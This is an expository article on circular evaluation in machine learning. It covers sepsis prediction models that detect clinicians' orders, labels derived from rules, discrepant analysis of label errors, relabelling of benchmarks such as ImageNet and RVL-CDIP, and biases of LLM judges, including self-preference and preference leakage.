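Unlike bilirubin, which a machine measures, "suspected infection" is inferred from what doctors do. Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022), in *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, describe the usual method, in which software looks for orders for antibiotics and body fluid cultures, then checks the SOFA score from 48 hours before the time of suspected infection to 24 hours after it. A model that receives medication orders can therefore "predict" sepsis by detecting that a doctor has already begun to treat it.

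Researchers can test how much a model depends on this by scoring only the predictions it made before anyone acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did so for a widely used model from Epic, a maker of hospital software. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used two official American definitions of sepsis instead of Sepsis-3. It evaluated the model by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

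The model's AUROC was 0.87 using all predictions up to discharge and 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another common check for sepsis) before that point. When Kamran and colleagues also excluded predictions made after the first such order, the AUROC fell to 0.47. With this restriction, the model flagged one in five sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold, and 95% of its alerts were for patients who never developed sepsis.

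The orders explain only part of the fall, because earlier predictions also have less data to go on. For comparison, the team built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may have contributed too. Each patient's score was the highest one before the cut-off, and patients who never got such an order were counted until they went home, so they had more time to reach a high score. This might help explain a result below 0.5. Still, the performance of Epic's model fell more than that of the simple one and ended up lower, as one would expect if it relied partly on the doctors' orders.

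Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated the check on version 2 of Epic's model, which a Massachusetts hospital group had trained on its own records with Sepsis-3 labels. Across 198,494 hospital visits, the model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, and they concluded that the model still performed well before doctors recognised sepsis.

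The check was weaker than it sounds because their Sepsis-3 labels define the onset of sepsis as the first culture or antibiotic. Predictions from before onset therefore already came before those events, or very nearly. The lactate order does not set the onset, and AUROC fell to 0.75 when they cut the data off at that order. A separate measure of precision rose, so the cut probably also changed the mix of patients. Still, 0.75 is well above chance, and version 2 may be a real improvement on version 1.

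High performance figures remain common in sepsis prediction. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review from September 2026, pooled 22 studies of predictions made more than four hours before sepsis onset or clinical confirmation and found an AUROC of 0.926. But doctors may want to act well before either point. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A warning five hours before onset would have been two hours late by that standard.

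Seemingly minor details of the rule also change the label. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, the number of admissions available for training ranged from 737 to 1,861, depending on how the researchers defined onset and how wide a window they allowed for the SOFA score.

### Faults that a rule invented

Rule-made labels are also common where no expert has looked at the data. Saydirasulov, Buriboev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis*, examined sensor logs that researchers use to test fault detectors. The logs came from ten smart homes where nobody had recorded real faults, so the fault labels came from simple rules. One rule marks a sensor as failing if it fires repeatedly at intervals of about two seconds. Another marks a conflict if something moves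 while the resident is out.

The team split the logs into 45,969 episodes, then trained a model on nine homes and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each home had been the test home once. The model had 13 general inputs, such as the number of events in each room, and three counts that restated the rules. The third count concerned doors that open at night, a "fault" that occurred only three times, so macro-F1 in the table is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for normal episodes and the other two faults.

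| Inputs | Macro-F1 | F1, failing sensor | F1, movement while out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.936 | 0.978 | 0.935 |
| Without the two-second count | 0.598 | 0.282 | 0.802 |
| Without the count of movement while out | 0.703 | 0.992 | 0.154 |
| Without any of the three rule counts | 0.383 | 0.274 | 0.109 |
| All 16, with shuffled labels | 0.263 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The middle rows are better evidence than the fall from 0.936 to 0.383, because any model gets worse if it loses its best inputs. Without the count used to label one fault, the model could no longer find that fault but still found the other. A random forest and a logistic regression also scored above 0.9 with the rule counts and below 0.4 without them.

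Basing the labels on a more scientific rule doesn't solve the problem, because a model can apparently recover a threshold whether or not the threshold means anything. Saydirasulov and colleagues labeled power readings from a real household using published standards for standby power and unusual consumption. Macro-F1 was 0.963 with all the inputs and 0.445 without the four that the thresholds used, and the small remaining advantage over shuffled labels could have been chance. The researchers then made up a meaningless rule based on the power draw of the refrigerator and the furnace, and the model learned it just as well, scoring 0.980.

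Labels from a single source can have a similar effect even if no formula connects them to the inputs. Vasquez's subject classifiers did much worse on hand-checked labels than on an archive's working labels. Vasquez also trained models on PubMed, a database of biomedical articles with carefully curated subject headings. These models scored about 0.95 for broad categories and 0.83 for narrow ones, which Vasquez treats as a reliable estimate of what such models can do. But the training and test labels again came from the same indexing system, so these scores may be partly circular too, even if the labels are better than the archive's.

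### Taking the inputs out, or forecasting them

The obvious remedy is to withhold the inputs that define the label from the model. The score then shows whether the other inputs can predict the label, and it can be disappointing, as it was for the liver. But the model loses some of the most useful information about the patient. Removing that information is also harder than deleting a column. A model given a smart home's raw sensor log can infer that a sensor fired every two seconds, even without a count.

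Removing inputs from the model also doesn't make the label correct. In Mannheim, Lindner and colleagues had senior doctors record a working diagnosis for every intensive-care patient each day, and collected 7,291 questionnaires in a year. Measured against those diagnoses, Sepsis-3 had a sensitivity of around 70% and a specificity of 92%. For the onset of sepsis, the figures were only about 55% and 83%. The doctors can also be wrong, and they agreed only slightly with one another about whether an infection was suspected, though almost perfectly about whether a patient had sepsis. But if their diagnoses are roughly right, a model that reproduced Sepsis-3 perfectly would miss close to a third of sepsis cases.

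Labels assigned by doctors let a project keep all its inputs, because no rule computes the label from them. Hagmann and Riezler concede that the doctors may have had the official definitions in mind, but consider the remaining circularity minimal because the doctors' labels agreed only weakly with Sepsis-3 (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A model trained on such labels linked *high* platelet counts with sepsis. SOFA counts only low platelets as a bad sign, so a model that had learned only the official rule could hardly have found this link.

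The other remedy keeps both the rule and the inputs but changes what the model predicts. In *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*, Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024) trained models to forecast a patient's measurements over the next 24 hours, then applied the Sepsis-3 rule to the forecasts. One of the two datasets had 131 measurements to forecast. A doctor can see which forecast value led to the warning, and the same forecasts can be used with a different definition without retraining. The method depends on accurate forecasts. One model's forecasts led to the right sepsis label in 90.1% of cases, while those of another model, trained differently, did so in 63.5%.

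Staniek and colleagues argue that forecasting clinical measurements and then applying the Sepsis-3 rule to them leaves "no room" for circularity. They are right that a later blood test can contradict a forecast, which is the kind of check Riezler's argument calls for. But this doesn't test the rule, so even perfect forecasts would miss every case that the rule misses. The record also shows suspected infection only through doctors' orders, so a full forecast of Sepsis-3 has to predict what doctors will do.

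Forecasting leaves another leak, which Hagmann and colleagues pointed out when they first suggested it. Many measurements change slowly, so a model can apply the scoring table to today's reading and usually predict tomorrow's score correctly. A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0 today has a liver score of 2, and will have the same score tomorrow if bilirubin stays between 2.0 and 5.9. If the laboratory doesn't repeat the test, software often carries the old value forward, as Lindner and colleagues did, and tomorrow's label is then computed from a number the model already has. SOFA also uses the worst reading from the past 24 hours, so a label for six hours from now depends partly on 18 hours of data already in the record.

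A 24-hour forecast like that of Staniek and colleagues can avoid the overlap between windows, but patients' scores still change slowly. Scoring a forecast of "no change" on the same patients shows how much this matters. If that forecast also gets close to 90%, most of the model's apparent skill is persistence. The most informative patients are those with a fresh measurement and a changed score, because the old reading gives the wrong answer for them.

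## What does a score mean when the labels contain errors?

Most labels can be wrong, unlike a liver score read off the official table. How much these errors distort a model's score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model gets the same items wrong.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take a test made up of yes-or-no questions. Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong label, $m$ the share that the model gets wrong, and $s$ the share that both get wrong, which are the shared errors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the model and the label agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Both are right on $1 - m - e + s$ of the items, where the $s$ makes up for subtracting the shared errors twice. Adding the items on which both are wrong gives the agreement:

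$$P = 1 - m - e + 2s$$

True accuracy, $\alpha$, is $1 - m$, so

$$\alpha = P + e - 2s$$

Evaluators can measure $P$, the model's rate of agreement with the labels, and may have a fair idea of $e$, the label error rate, but they rarely know $s$, the share of items on which the model repeats the label's error. If the labels are 96% right and a model agrees with 90% of them, $s$ can be anything from 0 to 4%. The model's true accuracy is 94% if it repeats none of the label errors and 86% if it repeats all of them.

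On this test, 4% of the labels are wrong, so a model that answered every item correctly would score 96%. A model that copied every label error and made no other mistakes would score 100%, although only 96% of its answers would be correct.

Now let $c$ be the share of the wrong labels that the model repeats, so that $s = ce$. Then

$$P - \alpha = e(2c - 1)$$

On a task with two classes, the score is too high if the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels, and too low if it repeats fewer than half. When label errors are independent of the model's errors, the model is as likely to be wrong on a mislabelled item as on any other. A model that is right 90% of the time then repeats 10% of the wrong labels. If 96% of the labels are right, it scores 86.8%. Independent errors therefore lower the score of any model that is right more than half the time.

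Label errors that are independent of the models' errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking, as long as most labels are right. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true difference of five points appears as four points on average. Errors that the models share with the labels can change the ranking, because the difference between two models' scores is the difference in their accuracy plus twice the difference in their rates of shared errors. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) similarly note that a comparison of two medical tests is strongly biased when one test shares errors with the reference and the other does not.

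With more than two possible answers, a model and a label can both be wrong and still disagree. The model's score minus its accuracy is then the share of items on which it matches a wrong label, minus the share on which it answers correctly but the label is wrong.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

Checking every label is expensive, so teams often check and correct only those that differ from a model's predictions. On a yes-or-no question, such a difference means that either the prediction or the label is wrong.

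Suppose a test has 1,000 such questions. The labels and model A are each wrong on 100 of them, and 60 of these errors are shared.

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 860 | 40 |
| Label wrong | 40 | 60 |

A agrees with the label on 860 + 60 = 920 items, so it scores 92%, two points above its true accuracy of 90%. The team gives the 80 disagreements to an adjudicator who never makes a mistake. The adjudicator sides with the label on 40 of them and with A on the other 40, so the team corrects the labels on the second 40. A now scores 96%.

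The labels improved from 90% to 94% correct, but A makes the same errors as the 60 labels that are still wrong, so its score is now six points too high, up from two. After a perfect review of the cases where a model disagrees with the labels, its score is always $\alpha + s$, its true accuracy plus its shared errors, so the score can never be below the true accuracy.

Model B is also right on 900 items, but its errors are independent of both A's errors and the label errors. It scored 82% on the original labels. On the corrected labels, it matches 846 of the 940 right labels and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, for a score of 85.2%. The two models are equally accurate, yet A leads by 10.8 points, slightly more than before the correction.

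If the team had reviewed B's disagreements instead, B would have scored 91%, because it shares only 10 errors with the original labels. Reviewing every item on which *either* model disagrees with the label would work better. The adjudicator would see 220 items, only 6 wrong labels would remain, and both models would score 90.6%. But that result depends on B's errors being independent of A's, and language models tend to make the same mistakes.

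### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect reference test, then sends only the samples on which they differ to a third test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019) reviewed 209 articles on judging medical tests when a perfect reference is missing or incomplete, and reports that discrepant analysis is "typically not recommended" because its estimates are biased. *Commercial Nucleic-Acid Amplification Tests for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Respiratory Specimens*, which pooled results from many studies, used figures calculated before the third test wherever possible, because those calculated afterward tend to overstate accuracy.

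*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed AI algorithm* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Where the software and the radiologist's report agreed, their shared answer became the reference. Where they differed, two readers reviewed the scan, and a third settled any disagreement between them. A clot that both the radiologist and the software missed therefore counted as a correct negative for both. The readers could also see the software's output, which may have influenced them.

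*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses. The researchers first reported how often the tests agreed, without assuming that either was right. For four of the viruses, they then retested the disputed samples with a third method and used the majority result as the reference. Retesting the undisputed samples would not have changed the reference, because two tests that agree already form a majority. A third method can correct errors the two tests share only if it is accurate enough to overrule both.

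A safer use of the third test is to investigate the disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* did this for a test cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The laboratories ran extra tests on disputed samples and published the findings, but calculated accuracy from the original results.

### Reviewing some of the agreements too

The better remedy is to also review a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agree. In the example, they agree on 920 items, and 60 of those agreements are wrong. If the adjudicator checks a random 200, about 13 will be wrong, which implies about 60 among all 920. A is then right on roughly 860 of the agreements and 40 of the disagreements, so its estimated accuracy is 90%. Chance could easily move this estimate by up to three points either way, but the adjudicator reviews only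 280 items instead of 1,000.

The team has to use the sample to estimate the errors it hasn't seen. If it only corrects the 13 labels and scores the model again, 47 shared errors remain and A gets 94.7%. Even if 100 randomly sampled agreements are all right, up to about 3% of the agreements could still be wrong. The adjudicator should see agreements and disagreements mixed together, without the model's answers, so that they check both groups equally carefully.

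Umemneku Chikere and colleagues mention medical versions of this design, but say researchers still need to establish whether it removes enough of the bias. One difficulty is that a real adjudicator also makes mistakes. Even a review of all 920 agreements would miss any mistakes the adjudicator shares with the model and the label.

Another approach is to adjust the score arithmetically. If the label error rate is known and the errors are independent, the equations above give

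$$\alpha = \frac{P - e}{1 - 2e}$$

For model A, the formula gives (0.92 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 102.5%. This impossible result shows that the model's errors are not independent of the label errors. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) makes a more detailed adjustment of this kind. It recalculates the software's accuracy under a range of assumed error rates for the radiologists who supplied the reference, treating their errors as independent of the software's. Some of the assumed rates also give impossible results, and the study reports how often this happens as a check on its assumptions. But a plausible result doesn't prove independence, and if the model shares many of the label errors, the adjustment moves the score in the wrong direction.

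### Which labels did the auditors check?

Audits of machine learning test sets have found label error rates from a fraction of a percent to more than 10%. Much of the variation comes from differences between the datasets, but some comes from how the auditors chose which items to check.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten popular datasets with confident learning, a technique that flags items whose labels conflict with a trained model's predicted probabilities. For most of the datasets, five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, along with its recorded label and the model's alternative. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged items were errors.

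Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the technique flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or about 6% of the set. The workers didn't check the other 44,560 images, so 6% is a minimum.

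Other teams have chosen ImageNet images differently. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) took ten random images from each of the 1,000 classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) aimed to correct the whole validation set, but kept the original label wherever all its models agreed with it. Five people reviewed each remaining image, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). This method is discrepant analysis with several models instead of one, so it misses only the errors that all the models repeat.

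The most thorough effort is ReImageNet, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators labeled all 50,000 images from scratch and drew a box around each object that stood out. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the figure from the flagged images. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

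Checking every image shows how many errors someone would miss by reviewing only the images where a model disagrees with the label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 103 image classifiers on the set and, after leaving out images that the annotators were unsure about, put the share of wrong labels at 11.1%. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, disagrees with the label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. These figures imply that someone who reviewed all of its roughly 12,500 disagreements would find a little under two thirds of the wrong labels and miss the rest, because ResNet-50 gives the same wrong label on those images.

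Guo also looked at the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with the label. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, so unanimous disagreement is a good sign that the label is wrong. But these images account for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. For the rest, at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the label.

These estimates are only as accurate as the new labels. According to Guo, ReImageNet and the relabelling from *Are we done with ImageNet?* agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Using the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Guo estimates that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. The ReImageNet annotators also saw labels suggested by models. Volkov and colleagues hid which model had made each suggestion, but acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

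### Errors that models learn

A review of disagreements can miss even more errors when the training labels contain the same mistakes as the test labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found this in a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents from tobacco lawsuits. The documents fall into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The compilers never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every document. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 31% among documents labeled as letters, and most of those that received a new label were memos.

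When Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the test pages, it found 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong or doubtful labels, depending on the model. It found the fewest with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models they tried. Even reviewing every page on which the model and the label disagreed would have found only 23.5% to 38.4%.

Some of the errors are easy to learn. The collection contains placeholder pages with the text "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholder pages in the test set, and the benchmark counted that as correct for 43 of them.

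Other errors don't depend on the content of the page. Lawyers had stamped reference numbers on most of the documents, and documents with nearby numbers tend to have the same label, right or wrong. Larson and Leach erased the numbers from the test pages to see how much the models relied on them. On pages with wrong, ambiguous or uncertain labels that they could not replace, the image classifiers' accuracy against the original labels fell by 11.6 to 18.3 points. On all the other pages, it fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points. The models had apparently used the numbers to reproduce labels that the pages did not support.

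This casts doubt on the highest published score for the benchmark, 98.8%. A model can be right more often than the labels it is scored against, despite Larson and Leach's comment that it cannot, because it may be right where a label is wrong. But a model with this score disagrees with the label on only about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The labels are wrong on 3,677 pages, of which 1,166 belong in another category and 2,511 fit no category. The model must therefore repeat at least 3,197 wrong labels, so its true accuracy is at most about 92%.

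### Looking beyond the flagged items

Some audits of language model tests have used random samples. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues reviewed 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they reviewed did. Because nobody had flagged these questions first, the results also cover errors that models share.

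*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 possible labeling errors in a test set of 8,552 pairs of chatbot replies, where people had marked the better reply in each pair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the flagged pairs and confirmed 191 errors. Flagged pairs were mislabeled about 1.7 times as often as random ones. But they make up only 5% of the test set, so at that rate they contain roughly 9% of the errors, and removing them would barely lower the error rate. The paper also reports that other models agreed with Gemini rather than the human labels on the disputed pairs, but this is weaker evidence if the models tend to judge replies in the same way.

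Some benchmark builders keep only the items that models get wrong, hoping to collect hard ones. This also collects mislabelled items, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. ImageNet-Hard contains images from several collections that one model could not classify correctly even after zooming in on each in 324 ways. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label among the accepted answers, although the benchmark's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

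Careful selection by people seems to reduce label errors. ImageNet-A is another set built from a model's failures, but annotators then picked clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

### Do the rankings change?

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the label errors they had identified did not change the rankings of ImageNet models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The researchers calculated that the small ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. The rankings might also have changed if someone had checked the images that the technique did not flag.

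Volkov and colleagues compared ten models using new labels for all the images. The top two and the bottom three kept their places, but EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, fell from third to fifth, overtaken by two models trained on images paired with text. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained five to six points, while EVA-02, the leader, gained only 0.05. Part of these gains comes from a more lenient rule that accepts any class the annotators found in the image.

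The images with a single correct class avoid that problem. Among them, EVA-02 beat GPT-5.4 by 96.9% to 80.9% where the original label was right, but lost by 46.1% to 35.6% where it was wrong. The mislabelled images may be harder, but that alone would be unlikely to reverse the order. More likely, EVA-02 had learned some of the errors from the training labels. Some of the suggestions shown to annotators came from multimodal language models, and this may also have helped models like GPT-5.4.

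Correcting the labels on the tobacco documents changed the ranking near the top. The table shows the percentage of documents each model got right. LayoutLMv3 and Donut are neural networks for reading documents. The third model, a linear SVM, is a much simpler classifier that uses the words on the page and a ready-made summary of the image.

| | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected training and test labels | Modern documents, original training labels |
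|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 95.2 | 94.9 | – | 78.9 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 |
| Linear SVM | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 89.8 |

The corrected test leaves out pages that nobody could confidently assign to one category. This made the test easier, yet the scores of Donut and LayoutLMv3 still fell. On the 1,166 pages with a new label, LayoutLMv3 repeated the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and gave the right one 15.7% of the time. The difference between these rates, averaged over all 36,446 pages that remained, means the wrong labels had added about 1.9 points to its score. For another SVM that used only the words, the rates were 56.8% and 34.6%, so the wrong labels had added about 0.7 points.

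The last column gives some outside support for the corrected ranking. On 1,002 mostly newer documents unrelated to tobacco, the SVM scored well above both networks. Most of LayoutLMv3's difficulty was with handwritten pages, though, so the gap may be weak evidence about other kinds of document. When Larson and Leach retrained the models on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 regained a small lead on the test and matched the SVM on the newer documents. LayoutLMv3 could therefore learn the correct categories, and it had done worse partly because it learned the errors in the original labels better than the SVM did.

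Correcting labels has also changed rankings on tests for language models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) created RePOPE by relabelling the images behind POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and the rankings shifted noticeably. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a test of systems that turn questions into database queries, and the rankings before and after were only weakly correlated. On three of the questions, the correction changed the marking of one system's answer from wrong to right and another's from right to wrong.

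Correcting label errors sometimes changes scores only slightly. Nearly a third of the images in the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard had no correct label. When Guo rescored models on this part using the classes that annotators had found in each picture, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

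## What happens when AI models write or grade the answers?

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades other models' answers or writes the reference labels. It can label thousands of items for far less than experts would charge. But it was trained on much of the same text as the models it assesses, so it may share many of their errors. A model that shares more of the judge's errors can then score higher than a better model.

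### Where the circle enters

Suppose a test asks which planet has the most known moons. Jupiter briefly held the record in early 2023, until astronomers reported dozens more around Saturn. A model trained on a lot of text from those months might therefore answer "Jupiter". The damage from this error depends on what the judge has to do.

- **A model writes the reference answers.** The answer key says "Jupiter". Every model with the same outdated information gets the point, and a model that says "Saturn" loses it.
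- **A model grades against human references.** The key says "Saturn", and the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches it. That is easy for one word and harder for a paragraph. In the contract-review tests in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a model decides whether an explanation means the same as one a human reviewer wrote. The circle can enter through that decision.
- **A model grades with no reference.** The judge has nothing to go on except what it learned in training, so "Jupiter" passes again.

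Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured what happens when a model writes the answers. They took multiple-choice questions with known answers, replaced the answer key with one strong model's answers, and scored other models against it. They repeated this with the most accurate model from each of several companies. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that wrote it, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company. Each key also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost a point whenever they were right and the key was wrong. A test like this can't show that a new model is better than the one that wrote the key.

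### Search systems that use their own examiner

A developer can also build the judge into the product. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with the 60 best entries to a 2024 contest at TREC, a long-standing series of search competitions. The judge was Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. The researchers scored every system with both Umbrela's grades and human grades, using NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a system for listing the most relevant documents first.

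At first the two sets of grades produced similar rankings of the systems. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.84. The team then sorted each system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored the systems again. Tau fell to 0.63 overall and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems, where the two rankings put about 28% of pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

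The simulation is a worst case because it sorted the documents by the same grades it then used for scoring. Sorting every system's results this way also made the systems more alike, and near-ties are easy to reverse, so some of the fall in tau may be unrelated to circularity. But near-ties can't explain the inflated scores. One of the original entries already used an LLM judge, and it scored 0.81 with Umbrela and 0.63 with the human assessors.

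Sorting by Umbrela's grades also improved the systems' scores on human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build a judge like Umbrela into their products, and evaluators need another way to score those products.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

The simplest test of self-preference is to count how often a judge picks its own answer over others, but a judge may do that because its answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without seeing who wrote them. The bias for one answer is the average rank it got from the seven other judges minus the rank it got from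 the model that wrote it. A positive value means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did on average.

All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. The largest was 2.94 places, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 even though it ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, because the other judges also ranked it highly. The smaller of the two Qwen models usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though still 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

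Removing the grading criteria made little difference, and showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so they were probably responding to something in the answers themselves. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on the length of the conversation. The doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were closer to the truth.

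A judge can favour its own answer because it makes the same mistake twice. A model that gives the wrong dose of a drug will probably approve the same dose when it grades, whoever wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a judge's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers in the same kind of case. Only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier research remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90% of the total effect by the paper's measure. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions where the judge had done badly, and it decreased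 when the judge reasoned at length before its verdict.

A judge model may pass a wrong answer because it is biased toward the answer's style or because it would have given the same answer. The reason matters for fixing the judge but makes little difference to the score.

The preference also extends to other models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), in which no model judged its own answers. Support for a family's answers was 6.7 percentage points higher among judges from that family than among judges from other families. A cruder measure, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly reflected how good the family's answers were. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi almost fair, but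 with answer quality held fixed, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (roughly, per word) to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adjusting for this removed 61% of the family effect, so familiarity may explain much of it. These judges were older models and not very reliable. They changed their verdict 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two answers.

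### When the judge's relative supplied the training data

A judge can also favour a model from another company if that model learned from the judge's writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge contests between the copies. Their leakage score takes a copy's win rate when its teacher, the model that wrote its training answers, is the judge. It then gives the percentage by which this exceeds the copy's average win rate across the two teachers in the contest. In an otherwise even contest, a score of 23.6% means each teacher picks its own student about 62% of the time.

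| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for one small model, Mistral 7B, mostly with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the score was close to zero. But the score compares two judges, so it would also be zero if GPT-4o and Llama both rated the same student higher because of its style.

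The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify the source was right 82% of the time, so the students had acquired a recognisable style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove the style but keep the content, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming.

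Leakage also depends on the training method. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Companies that train on another model's output seldom publish the details, so someone choosing a judge may not know which models are its students.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

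A panel of judges from several companies should average out any biases specific to one company's judge. It would also correct factual errors if its members made different ones, so Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on HELM, a collection of test results from Stanford, pairs of models agreed on about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options per question, chance would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

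Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, whichever company they came from. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that pattern. The HELM questions came from MMLU, the exam in which Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of questions contain an error. When the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will often give the same answer, and the calculation counts this as a shared mistake. These cases make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors because those models make few real ones.

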